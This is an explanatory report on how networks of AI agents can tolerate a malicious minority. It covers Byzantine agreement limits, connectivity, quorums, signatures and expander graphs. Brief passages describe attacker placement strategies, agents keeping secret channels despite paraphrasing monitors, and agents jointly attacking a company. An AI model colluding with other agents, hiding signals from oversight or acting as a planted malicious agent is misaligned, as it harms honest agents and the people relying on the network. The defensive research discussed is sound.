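# Can a network of AI systems resist a malicious minority, and which connections help?

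## What would it mean for a network of AI systems to resist a malicious minority?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI systems, or agents, that act with some independence and affect one another, either by sending messages or by changing something they share, such as a document or a market price. Some agents may be malicious because an outsider broke into them, a developer trained them badly without noticing, or somebody planted them on purpose. Researchers have long studied whether the other members of a computer network can still reach sound decisions in this situation, and how much that depends on which members can communicate with each other, but they have only recently begun to study this for AI agents.

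The question is recent because AI agents have only lately begun to work in large groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that on 8 September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 autonomous agents under their direction had found a "singularity" in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October 2026, Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reported that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for messaging each other. Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher whom that article cites, had no evidence that the Navier–Stokes problem needed 10,000 agents, and a thousand might have done nearly as well. Two months before the announcement, hundreds of OpenAI agents had jointly attacked the AI developer Hugging Face.

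Researchers had already identified the structure of such groups as a risk. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list "network effects" among seven risk factors, meaning that a small change in the agents or their pattern of connections can dramatically change the whole group's behaviour. They expect networks of AI agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than the human networks they replace, and they want researchers to test how well cooperation in such networks survives malicious members. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, identifies a gap in the theory. Computer scientists have long known how to make distributed systems tolerate faulty machines, but AI agents communicate in free-form language, and nobody yet knows how much security reduces performance when they do. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class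 Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (July 2026) gives the network's layout as one reason why some multi-agent systems fail in one place and others fail everywhere.

### The network as a graph

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Here each point is an agent, and each line, or link, is a channel over which two agents exchange something. An agent's neighbours are the agents it is linked to, and its degree is the number of links it has. A graph is regular if every agent has the same degree. A path is a chain of links from one agent to another.

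Papers on language-model agents use the same picture with small variations. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), every link carries messages both ways. In *INFA-Guard* (2026), links have a direction, so one agent may receive messages from another without being able to reply. Each agent in *INFA-Guard* consists of a language model, a role, a memory and external tools such as a search engine.

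For example, a network of 10,000 agents, 1,000 of them malicious, has 500,000 links if each agent has 100, because each link joins two agents. Linking every agent to every other would take almost 50 million. The 500,000 links can be arranged in many ways, two of which matter throughout this report.

In a *ring lattice* the agents stand in a circle, and each is linked to the 50 nearest agents on either side. In a *random-looking graph* each agent starts with 100 loose ends, and the designer joins the ends at random, discarding duplicates and links from an agent to itself. Both graphs are regular with degree 100, so an agent that counts its own links cannot tell them apart. But a message in the ring lattice moves at most 50 places per step, so it needs 100 steps to reach the far side of the circle. In the random-looking graph about 63% of the agents are within two steps of any agent, and nearly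 all are within three.

Path length matters because every agent on a path can alter what it passes on. Suppose a randomly chosen tenth of the agents are malicious. A message that crosses the ring passes through 99 intermediaries, and the probability that all of them are honest is 0.9 to the power of 99, or about 1 in 34,000. A message that takes three steps has two intermediaries, and both are honest 81% of the time. The sender in the ring could try many routes, but then the receiver would have to work out which of the conflicting copies to believe.

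A *star* is the opposite of both. One agent, the hub, is linked to the other 9,999, and they are linked only to the hub. If the hub is honest, the star works rather well, because the hub hears from every agent and the honest ones easily outvote the 1,000 liars. If the hub is malicious, it controls everything the other agents hear, so one corrupt agent out of 10,000 is enough to mislead the rest. It is easy to build something close to a star by accident. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, the documentation of a coding product, describes named agents that coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work. If every result has to pass that verifier, the verifier is a hub for approving results, however freely the agents communicate on the board.

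The links can also carry different kinds of information: answers to questions, votes, reports on whether another agent has behaved properly, or updates to a model that several agents are training together. Agents may also share memory by writing to a store that others read later. Memory is the worst of these to have corrupted because a false entry, unlike a false message, stays in the store and can mislead every agent that later reads it. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* notes that once memory is involved, rolling a system back to a clean state is much harder than it is for a single agent.

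### Honest, crashed and Byzantine agents

An honest agent is one that follows the agreed procedure and is not under an attacker's direction, but it can still be wrong. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested whether the model could still answer ten factual questions from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, although no agent in the chain was malicious. A network has to cope with such errors even without an attacker, and a malicious agent can hide among them because its lies look like honest agents' mistakes.

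The mildest kind of failure is a crash, in which an agent stops sending messages. Its neighbours then have 99 reports instead of 100, but none of the 99 is false.

A *Byzantine* agent may do anything. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which imagines an army camped around an enemy city, whose generals must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Loyal generals follow the algorithm, but traitors "may do anything they wish". A Byzantine agent may therefore follow the algorithm perfectly for a year, coordinate with other Byzantine agents, or fall silent and pass for a crashed one. Its most useful tactic is to tell one neighbour "yes" and another "no". In 1980, the same three researchers had used this kind of fault in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* to disprove a general assumption among engineers that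 a system of three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

A guarantee that holds against arbitrary behaviour is useful even though most faults are mundane, because the designer does not have to guess what an attacker will do. Such guesses are likely to be wrong when the attackers are agents that can reason about the defences they face.

### Capture, sabotage and being wrong together

A malicious minority can win in two ways. In *capture*, it determines what the honest agents decide or believe. In *sabotage*, it stops the network from deciding or from doing its job well. Protecting the network against one can make the other easier.

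Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 agents are malicious, and a plan passes only if every agent votes for it. The malicious agents can't pass a plan by themselves, so capture is hard, but any one of them can block every plan. If 500 votes are enough, the malicious agents can no longer block a plan that the honest agents support, but they can pass any plan without an honest vote. A threshold from 1,001 to 9,000 votes avoids both problems. Every plan that passes then has at least one honest supporter, and the honest agents can pass a plan on their own when they all agree.

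Defences that alter messages have a similar drawback. Schroeder de Witt reports a test on ChatDev, a system in which language-model agents write software together. A paraphraser reworded all the agents' messages to destroy any secret signals between them. Without the paraphraser, 15 of 50 attempts to build a small game succeeded fully, but only 3 or 4 did with it, depending on the method of paraphrasing. Some of the hidden channels still survived.

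Agreement is also different from truth. Lamport and colleagues require that all loyal generals decide on the same plan (condition A) and that a small number of traitors cannot make them adopt a bad plan (condition B). They define condition A precisely but do not try to define condition B, because that would require saying what a bad plan is. Instead, they argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals were almost evenly split, in which case neither decision could be called bad.

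In the running example, 1,000 malicious votes can reverse the result of 9,000 honest ones only when the honest margin is below 1,000, which means that the honest majority has fewer than 5,000 votes, or about 55.6%. (This assumes that everyone sees the same votes, which the network has yet to ensure.) The argument that neither decision is bad when the honest votes are nearly evenly split is reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, where the generals' opinions are the best guide anyone has. It is much weaker for questions that have a right answer. If a problem is hard enough that only 54% of the honest agents get it right, then 4,860 vote for the correct answer and 4,140 for the wrong one. The malicious agents add their 1,000 votes to the wrong answer, and the network adopts it by 5,140 votes to 4,860.

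If most honest agents make the same mistake, they will agree on a falsehood even with no attacker present. No protocol for reaching agreement can prevent that, so only a check outside the vote can catch the error. Mathematics sometimes has such a check. The proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so it doesn't matter how many of the agents believed it. Few of the decisions that people might hand to a network of agents have a comparable check.

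### What a claim of robustness has to fix

To test the claim that a network tolerates 1,000 malicious agents, we need to know who decides where those agents sit in the network, whether the set of malicious agents can change, and what the honest agents know. The fault bound, usually written *f*, is the largest number of malicious agents that a guarantee allows out of *n* agents, here 1,000 out of 10,000. This bound is an assumption about the world that can't be derived mathematically, and a guarantee for 1,000 malicious agents does not cover 1,001.

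A network's resistance depends on how the malicious agents' positions are chosen. If they are chosen at random, an honest agent has on average 10 malicious agents among its 100 neighbours. Only about one honest agent in 500 has 20 or more, and in practice none has 50. This holds for both the ring lattice and the random-looking graph. An honest agent that goes with the majority of its neighbours' reports is then fairly safe, provided its honest neighbours are mostly right. Even the star does tolerably, because its hub has a 90% chance of being honest.

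If an attacker can choose which agents are malicious, it will choose the hub in the star. In the ring lattice, no link reaches further than 50 places, so 50 malicious agents in a row form a barrier that no link crosses. Two such barriers, or 100 agents, split the ring in half. With all 1,000, the attacker can build 20 barriers and divide the honest agents into 20 stretches of 450. The malicious agents then control what passes between the stretches. Or the attacker can put a malicious agent in every second place along a stretch of 2,000, so that half the neighbours of about 950 honest agents are malicious. In the random-looking graph, surrounding an agent still takes 100 malicious neighbours, but it cuts off hardly anyone else, so 1,000 malicious agents can isolate only about ten honest agents this way. The random-looking graph is harder to divide because it has a property called expansion,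 which means that every group of up to half the agents has many links leading out of it.

Results about accidental failure therefore do not transfer to attacks. *ResMAS* (2026) found that groups of language-model agents became more resilient to random agent failures as they gained agents and links. But an attacker does not spread its agents evenly, and each extra link to a malicious agent lets it lie to one more agent.

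A guarantee must also specify whether the set of malicious agents can change. The easiest case to analyse is an attacker who chooses 1,000 agents before the system starts. An adaptive attacker waits to see which agents matter and corrupts those. A mobile attacker can also release some agents and take over others. If it moves to a new 1,000 each day, it will have controlled all 10,000 within ten days without ever controlling more than 1,000 at once. The links may change too. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* assumes a fixed graph, which is a sensible starting point. But Hammond and colleagues point out that an update by a model developer could inadvertently connect or disconnect a vast number of agents. A guarantee proved for the old graph may then not hold for the new one.

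The last thing to specify is what the honest agents know. For their basic algorithm, Lamport and colleagues assume that every message arrives unaltered, that its receiver knows who sent it, and that an agent can detect when an expected message is missing. They also start with generals who can all reach each other directly. An agent in the running example has 100 neighbours and may know nothing about the network beyond them. It may not know how many agents there are, or how many malicious ones to allow for. To find out whether it is in a ring lattice or a random-looking graph, it would have to ask its neighbours who their neighbours are, and some of them lie.

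Resistance also depends on what the attacker knows. A designer might hope to keep the layout secret so that nobody can find the hub or the right places for a barrier. *Illusion* (2026) considers an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the layout but has the agents' messages, in order, and tries to reconstruct the layout from them. It aims to make that reconstruction harder. Until somebody shows that such protection works, the cautious assumption is that the attacker knows the whole layout and the honest agents do not.

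## How many honest agents and links does exact agreement require?

In the late 1970s, engineers at SRI International, a research institute in California, were designing SIFT, an aircraft-control computer that had to keep working when some of its processors failed. At first they assumed that the processors could settle any disagreement by a simple majority vote. Pease and colleagues recall that the designers only gradually realised this was not enough, because a faulty processor can send different information to different processors, which then count different votes.

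The theory that grew out of this problem sets an exact limit on the number of malicious agents and a separate limit on how sparsely the agents may be linked. For 10,000 agents with 100 links each, the second limit is much stricter.

### Agreement and validity

Suppose every agent holds a value, such as a vote or a sensor reading. Pease and colleagues want all honest agents to end up with the same list of everybody's values, in which each honest agent's entry is the value it really holds. The entries for malicious agents may be anything, as long as they are the same on every honest agent's list. The honest agents don't have to find out which agents are malicious. Once they have the same list, they can all apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote, and get the same result.

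To build the list, the agents repeat one task for each member, which is to get that member's value to all the others. Lamport and colleagues describe the task as a commander sending an order to his lieutenants, and they set two conditions:

- *Agreement*: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- *Validity*: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. Lieutenants who always retreat will agree with each other, and lieutenants who follow the order the commander gave them directly will satisfy validity. Meeting both conditions is hard when the commander may be a traitor.

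### Why one traitor defeats two loyal generals

A commander and two lieutenants exchange unsigned messages, and one of the three is a traitor. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2, the traitor, tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Validity requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and each lieutenant truthfully tells the other what he heard. Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he has to attack again. Lieutenant 2 is in the same position with the orders reversed, so he has to retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore fail to agree.

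More discussion doesn't help, since the traitor can keep his story consistent for as long as the others keep asking. Pease and colleagues prove that no procedure works for three members even with an infinite number of rounds of messages. (Lamport and colleagues give the informal version above and then warn the reader to distrust it, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results in this field.)

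Larger groups also can't guarantee agreement if a third or more of their members are malicious. Suppose a procedure let 9,999 agents tolerate 3,333 malicious ones. Three generals could then use it by each simulating 3,333 of the agents. A single traitor would control 3,333 simulated agents, which the procedure tolerates, so the two loyal generals would reach agreement. We have just seen that this is impossible, so no such procedure exists. The same argument works for groups of other sizes, so *n*, the number of agents, must be at least 3*f* + 1, where *f* is the number of malicious agents to be tolerated. With 10,000 agents, *f* can be at most 3,333.

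Lamport and colleagues find the same one-third limit when agreement need only be approximate, as with generals who must attack within ten minutes of one another. Some experimenters report that language-model agents exceed this limit, but they tested particular attacks, while the theorem covers the worst possible one.

Agreement is possible when *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. For example, with four generals, one of them a traitor, the commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If the commander is loyal, each loyal lieutenant gets the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, so the traitor's version is outvoted two to one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report honestly, so they all have the same three versions. They apply the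 same rule to those versions and reach the same decision, even if the commander sent each of them a different order.

For larger *f*, the lieutenants also have to relay each other's reports, then reports of those reports, and so on through *f* + 1 rounds. The number of messages in this original method grows so fast that it has nearly 4,000 digits for 10,000 agents and 1,000 traitors. Dolev and Strong, in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, reduced it to a number a computer could handle, but they proved that no method can guarantee agreement in fewer than *f* + 1 rounds. With 1,000 traitors, that means 1,001 rounds, or about 17 minutes at one round per second.

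### Quorums

The one-third limit also follows from counting votes. A *quorum* is a group large enough for its support to settle a question. If two of seven agents are malicious, a quorum can't require more than five members, because the malicious two may refuse to answer, leaving the honest five waiting forever for a sixth.

Any two groups of five out of seven have at least three members in common, since 5 + 5 − 7 = 3. Up to two of those three may be malicious and may have told each group something different, but at least one is honest and told both groups the same thing. So one group can't support "attack" while the other supports "retreat".

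This fails with six agents, because a quorum can have only four members, and two groups of four may share just two agents, both malicious. In general, a quorum can have at most *n* − *f* members. Two quorums of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* agents, and this overlap must be larger than *f*, so *n* must again be greater than 3*f*. Pease and colleagues use the same overlap in their proof that the general algorithm works, with groups of more than (*n* + *f*)/2 members.

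In the running example, a threshold between 1,001 and 9,000 votes was enough to prevent both forged approvals and blocked plans, provided that everyone saw the same votes. If the malicious agents can show different votes to different agents, the minimum threshold must be higher. Suppose the threshold is 5,500. Half the honest agents, 4,500 of them, support plan A, and the other half support plan B. The 1,000 malicious agents tell the first half that they support A and the second half that they support B, so each half sees its own plan pass. With a threshold of 5,501, any two winning groups share at least 1,002 agents, of whom at least two are honest. Honest agents don't vote for both plans, so the two plans can't both pass.

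### How many links

All of this assumes that every agent can send messages directly to every other. When agents have to relay messages, the relaying agents may lie too. Lamport and colleagues had an algorithm for some such networks, but it needed more links than necessary. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, showed that agreement is possible if and only if *f* is less than a third of the number of agents and less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal splits the network. Connectivity must therefore be at least 2*f* + 1.

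To see why 2*f* is too few, suppose that removing 2*f* agents would cut the network into a left part and a right part, and split those agents into two groups of *f*. An honest agent on the left sends a value to an honest agent on the right, who receives "yes" through the first group and "no" through the second. Either the sender said "yes" and the second group changed it, or the sender said "no" and the first group changed it. Both explanations require only *f* dishonest agents, so both are consistent with the fault bound. The receiver has no other evidence to decide between them, because every message from the left passes through one group or the other. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) later gave simpler rigorous proofs of limits like this one.

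One more go-between makes reliable delivery possible. In a network with connectivity 2*f* + 1, any two agents have at least 2*f* + 1 paths between them that share no intermediary. The sender sends its value along all of them. At most *f* of the paths contain a liar, so at least *f* + 1 true copies arrive, and no false version can arrive by more than *f* separate paths. The receiver therefore accepts a value when *f* + 1 copies of it agree. This works if the sender is honest, but a malicious sender may send different values along different paths, so the agents still have to compare what they received, as the four generals did.

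The agents need to know the list of members and the value of *f*, but not the layout of the network. In *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, Dolev (1981) has them flood the network with copies of each message, and each copy carries a record of its route. A malicious agent could leave its own name off the record, so each honest agent adds the name of the neighbour that sent it the copy. Every false copy then carries the name of at least one malicious agent, so *f* malicious agents can produce at most *f* false copies whose routes have no name in common.

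In the running example, each agent has 100 links and would be cut off if its 100 neighbours disappeared, so the network's connectivity can't exceed 100. The condition 2*f* + 1 ≤ 100 then gives *f* = 49. The network can guarantee exact agreement against at most 49 malicious agents out of 10,000, or about half a percent, whereas it could tolerate 3,333 if every agent were linked to every other. To tolerate the 1,000 malicious agents in the example, each agent would need at least 2,001 links. The network would then need about 10 million links in total, a fifth of the number needed to link every pair of agents.

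Rearranging each agent's 100 links doesn't help. The ring lattice has connectivity 100, the most that its degree allows, and the random-looking graph almost certainly does too, so the theorem gives both a limit of 49. An attacker with 100 agents can cut the ring in half but not the random-looking graph. The limit is the same for both because the theorem is about agreement among *all* honest agents. With 50 malicious agents, an attacker can control half of one victim's neighbours, and agreement among all honest agents is no longer guaranteed, even if the other 9,949 agree. A designer willing to give up a few such victims can aim for almost-everywhere agreement instead, for which the arrangement of the links matters a great deal.

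### What signatures change

A digital signature is data attached to a message. Only the signer can produce it, and anyone can check it. The signature stops a malicious relay from changing what an honest agent said, but the relay can still refuse to pass the message on.

With signed messages, three generals can cope with one traitor. A traitorous lieutenant can't invent an order to retreat because he can't forge the commander's signature. A traitorous commander can sign two contradictory orders, but when the lieutenants show each other the orders, they both know he is the traitor. They then follow the same default rule, such as retreating.

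In a larger group, the traitors could hold back a second signed order until the last moment and show it to only one honest agent, who would have no time to tell the rest. Lamport and colleagues prevent this by having each agent add its own signature when it passes on a new order. An order that arrives in the last round must carry *f* + 1 signatures, so at least one signer is honest and has already sent the order to everyone else. If all agents have direct links to each other, this works for any number of traitors.

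Signatures also relax the requirement on the links, so that the honest agents only need to reach one another along paths of honest agents. In the running example, an attacker needs 100 agents to surround a victim, so the number of malicious agents the network is guaranteed to tolerate, wherever the attacker places them, rises from 49 to 99. That is still only about a tenth of the 1,000 malicious agents. If the 1,000 are scattered at random, the honest agents will almost certainly stay connected in both the ring lattice and the random-looking graph, and signed messages then allow all 9,000 to agree. Most of the practical value of signatures in a sparse network therefore depends on the malicious agents being scattered at random.

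A signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. Malicious agents can sign false reports of their own observations and vote as they like, so a majority vote over the signed values is only safe when the honest agents outnumber them. This requires *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1, which a later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues also gives for systems with signatures. Dolev and Strong's minimum of *f* + 1 rounds also applies with signatures. Dolev and Reischuk showed in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement* that the number of messages still grows like *n* + *f*² in the worst case, which is roughly a million for the running example.

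### What slow messages cost

So far, we have assumed that an agent can always tell when an expected message is missing. To do that, it needs to know the longest time a message can take. AI agents may work on a problem for a minute or a day, and an agent that has gone silent looks just like one that is still thinking.

In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if there is no limit on delays, a single crash can prevent a decision, even when no agent lies and every message to a working agent eventually arrives. They show that any procedure has a starting position from which both outcomes are still possible, and that an unlucky order of deliveries can keep postponing the step that would settle the outcome. In terms of the earlier distinction, this is sabotage rather than capture, because the agents may never decide but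 will not decide wrongly.

Gafni and Losa (2023), in *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20*, state the result only for deterministic procedures, in which no agent makes a random choice. Rabin's *Byzantine Generals* describes a randomised procedure that works without any limit on delays and takes a small number of rounds on average, however many agents there are.

The other solution is to assume a little about timing. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer consider networks in which message delays have a limit that nobody knows, or a known limit that holds only after some unknown time. Their procedures never produce disagreement, however late messages are, and reach a decision once messages arrive on time. The table applies their results to 10,000 agents that are all directly linked to each other, and gives the largest number of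 faulty agents that a deterministic procedure can tolerate.

| Kind of fault | Known limit on delays | Limit unknown, or holds only eventually | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any number | 4,999 | 0 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | any number | 3,333 | 0 |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0 |

Signatures make no difference in the middle column because an agent can't wait for more than *n* − *f* answers, since the other *f* may never come. But the *f* agents it didn't hear from may be honest and slow, while *f* of those that answered are malicious. Signed contradictions would expose the malicious agents, but perhaps only after two groups have made opposite decisions. Any two groups large enough to decide must therefore share an honest agent, which again requires at least 3*f* + 1 agents. A network of AI agents spread over many companies' servers probably belongs in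 this column. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) tried to make agreement usable in real systems because they judged earlier algorithms too slow or too dependent on known delays.

### Agreement on what?

If all these conditions hold, the honest agents agree, and if they all began with the same value, they keep it. Dwork and colleagues call the second property strong unanimity. (Weak unanimity demands it only when no agent is faulty, which is little use against an attacker.)

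Strong unanimity applies only when all honest agents begin with the same answer. If 8,999 begin with one answer and one begins with another, a procedure could settle on the lone agent's answer without violating strong unanimity. The shared list of Pease and colleagues gives more protection, since every honest vote appears on it and a majority vote would go to the 8,999. But the outcome still depends on the rule for choosing an answer from the list. Suppose 9,000 honest agents divide evenly among ten answers to a hard question, 900 to each, and the network adopts whichever answer has the most votes. The 1,000 malicious agents can then win by all voting for an eleventh answer that no honest agent believes.

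None of this makes the agreed value correct, either. Lamport and colleagues describe a missile-defence system in which several computers read the same radar. If the radar is faulty, their algorithm can ensure that all the computers use the same reading, but that reading may be meaningless. They therefore recommend having several radars as well as several computers. Strong unanimity also requires all 9,000 honest agents to keep a false value if they all begin with it.

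## What do expander graphs add when each agent has few links?

Dolev's theorem gives the ring lattice and the random-looking graph the same limit of 49 malicious agents, although the ring is much easier to cut in half. The theorem relies on connectivity, which measures how small a successful attack can be. The two graphs differ greatly in expansion, which limits how much damage an attack can do.

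### Measuring expansion

A graph's *edge expansion* is the lowest ratio of outgoing links to members in any group of at most half the agents. On the ring lattice, a group of 5,000 agents in a row has 1,275 outgoing links at each end (50 from the last agent, 49 from the one before it, and so on). The two ends together give about half a link per member. In a good random-looking graph, every group of up to 5,000 agents has at least 40 outgoing links per member.

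*Vertex expansion* counts the agents just outside the group instead of the links. The row of 5,000 has only 100 outside neighbours, which are the two barriers of 50 that split the ring. *Expanders* (2018) informally defines an expander as a graph in which every group has an outside neighbourhood comparable in size to the group itself. (This can only apply to groups that leave enough of the network outside.)

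Nobody can check every group, because the number of possible groups has about 3,000 digits. Mathematicians use eigenvalues instead. Suppose each agent holds a number and replaces it with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. For some patterns of numbers, this step multiplies every number by the same constant. Each such constant is an eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. If every agent has 100 links and holds the number 1, every agent gets 100, so 100 is an eigenvalue. In a regular graph, the largest eigenvalue is the degree, *d*.

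The *spectral gap* is the difference between the largest eigenvalue and the second-largest. On the ring lattice, take numbers that rise and fall slowly around the circle. Each agent's neighbours hold almost the same number as the agent itself, so the step multiplies the pattern by nearly 100. The second eigenvalue is about 99.98 and the gap is 0.02. In the random-looking graph, an agent's neighbours are a sample of the whole network, and their high and low numbers largely cancel. The second eigenvalue is then about 19.9 and the gap about 80. The course notes *Expander graphs and their applications* give the inequality that connects the gap to edge expansion, *h*:

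(d − λ₂)/2 ≤ h ≤ √(2d(d − λ₂))

Here λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue. The left side gives 40 links per member for the random-looking graph, and the right side shows that the ring's edge expansion is below 2.

No large regular graph can have a second eigenvalue much below 2√(d − 1), a limit known as the Alon–Boppana bound. A *Ramanujan graph* is a regular graph whose eigenvalues, apart from *d* itself (and −*d* in some graphs), all lie between −2√(d − 1) and 2√(d − 1). With 100 links per agent, that range is −19.9 to 19.9. The first explicit constructions used advanced algebra and required *d* − 1 to be prime, so they don't work for 100 links. A designer can instead draw the links at random. Friedman proved that large random regular graphs almost always come close to the Ramanujan limit, and Huang, McKenzie and Yau (2024), in *Ramanujan Property and Edge Universality of Random Regular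 Graphs*, proved that about 69% of them are Ramanujan. Both results concern networks that grow without limit, so they don't guarantee that any particular graph of 10,000 agents comes close. However, a designer who has the whole graph can compute its eigenvalues and draw another if they fall too far outside the range.

Random graphs expand well because any given group is very unlikely to be poorly connected to the rest of the network. A group of 1,000 agents with 100 links each has 100,000 link ends to be paired at random, and most of them would have to pair with each other even though nine-tenths of the available ends belong to outsiders. There are many possible groups, but this is so unlikely for each one that the probabilities still add up to almost zero. Dwork, Peleg and colleagues (1988) do this calculation in *Fault Tolerance in Networks of Bounded Degree* for graphs with *d* links per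 agent, where *d* can be as low as five. In almost all of these graphs, every group up to some fixed fraction of the network has at least *d* − 3 times as many outside neighbours as members.

### How many agents can an attacker surround?

The *expander mixing lemma* turns eigenvalues into a limit on what an attacker can achieve. Let S and T be two groups of agents, and add up the number of neighbours that each member of S has in T. If the links were spread perfectly evenly, the total would be d|S||T|/n, where |S| and |T| are the sizes of the groups. The lemma limits the total to

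d|S||T|/n + λ√(|S||T|)

where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value. To prove it, give each member of T the number 1 and everyone else 0. This pattern is the sum of a constant, |T|/n for every agent, and a remainder that adds up to zero. The constant part produces the even share. Summing over neighbours can stretch the remainder by a factor of at most λ, so the total can't stray far from the even share when λ is small.

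In the running example, let T be the 1,000 malicious agents and S the honest agents with at least half their neighbours malicious. Each member of S has at least 50 neighbours in T, although its even share is only 10. The lemma therefore requires

50|S| ≤ 10|S| + 19.9√(1,000|S|)

which holds only if |S| is at most 247. The attacker can place its 1,000 agents anywhere in a Ramanujan graph and still put no more than 247 honest agents in this position. (A slightly sharper version of the lemma lowers the limit to 222.)

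On the ring lattice, an attacker that corrupts every second agent along a stretch of 2,000 leaves about 950 honest agents with at least half of their neighbours corrupted. Most of these agents have exactly half. If the attacker instead corrupts 51 of every 101 agents in a row, about 930 honest agents have a corrupted majority among their neighbours. With the ring's λ of 99.98, the lemma's limit on the number of such agents is over 6,000, which is too high to offer useful protection.

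The figure of 247 is an upper bound that the attacker may not be able to reach. An attacker that fills half of one victim's neighbourhood, then half of the next one's, and so on, runs out of agents after a little over 20 victims. A cleverer attacker could look for victims that share many neighbours, but a random-looking graph has few of them.

The same lemma limits how many honest agents an attacker can cut off. A group that is cut off has links only among its own members and to malicious agents. The inequality then implies that 1,000 malicious agents can separate at most 52 honest ones from the rest, so at least 8,948 can still reach each other through honest agents. On the ring, the same attacker can divide the honest agents into 20 stretches of 450. Splitting the honest agents of the Ramanujan graph in half would take more than 6,000 malicious agents. According to *The Effect of Faults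 on Network Expansion*, Upfal proved more generally that a suitable expander with a constant number of links per agent loses at most a constant multiple of *f* agents, whichever *f* agents fail.

These limits weaken quickly as the malicious minority grows. With 1,000 malicious agents, at most 247 honest agents can have half their neighbours malicious. That maximum rises to 880 with 2,000 malicious agents and to 2,970 with 3,000. With 4,000, the lemma gives no useful limit. Adding links lowers the maximum, but slowly. With 1,000 malicious agents, doubling each agent's links to 200 lowers it from 247 to 124.

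### Random and chosen placement

If the malicious agents are chosen at random, the probability that a given honest agent has 50 or more malicious neighbours is less than 1 in 10²³ in either layout, so an agent that polls its neighbours gains almost nothing from expansion. Expansion still helps messages that must cross the network, because it keeps their paths short.

The number of links each agent needs also depends on whether faults are random or chosen by an attacker. *Agreement in the presence of faults, on networks of bounded degree* (1996) presents networks that tolerate a constant fraction of randomly located faults with a fixed number of links per agent, however large the network grows. In *Efficient Constructions for Almost-everywhere Secure Computation*, Jayanti, Raghuraman and Vyas (2019) show that many networks with a fixed number of links per agent can tolerate such faults. When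 an attacker chooses which agents to corrupt, their networks need a number of links per agent that grows like the logarithm of the number of agents.

If the designer draws the links at random after the attacker has picked its 1,000 agents, those agents end up in random positions, however carefully the attacker picked them. This protection is lost if the attacker can see the links and then corrupt more agents. It is also unsafe to assume random placement when the designer links agents that run in the same data centre, because a single break-in may then corrupt a whole neighbourhood.

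### Misled experts

A few liars can do more damage if other agents repeat what they say. *How Robust is the Wisdom of the Crowds?* (Alon, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies a network in which a fraction µ of the agents are experts with first-hand evidence about a yes-or-no question. Every other agent adopts the majority opinion of the experts among its neighbours, or picks an answer by coin toss if those experts are tied or it has no expert neighbours. An observer who doesn't know which agents are experts or how they are linked then takes the majority opinion of all the agents. The network is robust if that majority is very likely to be right.

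The paper's *weak adversary* chooses which agents are the experts, but each expert is still right with probability ½ + δ. In a star, this adversary makes the hub an expert. If the hub happens to be wrong, all the non-experts are wrong with it, so the majority is mistaken almost half the time when δ is small. Alon and colleagues prove that no such attack works if every agent has few enough links. In a large network, the majority is right with probability at least 1 − ε if no agent has more than

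c · εδ⁴µn / log(1/ε)

links, where *c* is a constant and ε is smaller than both µ and δ. The limit on links is a fraction of the whole network, so this condition excludes large hubs but allows quite popular agents. It also can't be relaxed very far, because a network made of many separate stars can fail when its hubs have somewhat more links than this.

The *strong adversary* also chooses which experts are wrong, although the proportion of wrong experts stays fixed at ½ − δ. Limiting each agent's links is no longer enough. For example, suppose a network has 10,000 agents, including 1,000 experts, of whom 750 are right and 250 are wrong. 1,250 agents form 250 groups of five, with links only inside each group, and the other 8,750 have no links. The adversary puts one wrong expert in each group, so all 1,250 members are wrong, and leaves the 750 correct experts among the isolated agents, where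 nobody hears them. The remaining 8,000 isolated agents toss coins, and the wrong answer wins by about 5,250 to 4,750, although no agent has more than four links.

In an expander the adversary can't isolate the correct experts like this. Alon and colleagues show that the majority is certain to be right against even the strong adversary if

d²/λ² > 1 / (δ²µ(1 − µ + 2δµ))

For a Ramanujan graph, it is enough that *d* is at least 4/[δ²µ(1 − µ + 2δµ)]. If a tenth of the agents are experts and 60% of them are right, this condition requires about 4,350 links per agent. In a network of 10,000 agents, each would be linked to close to half of the others.

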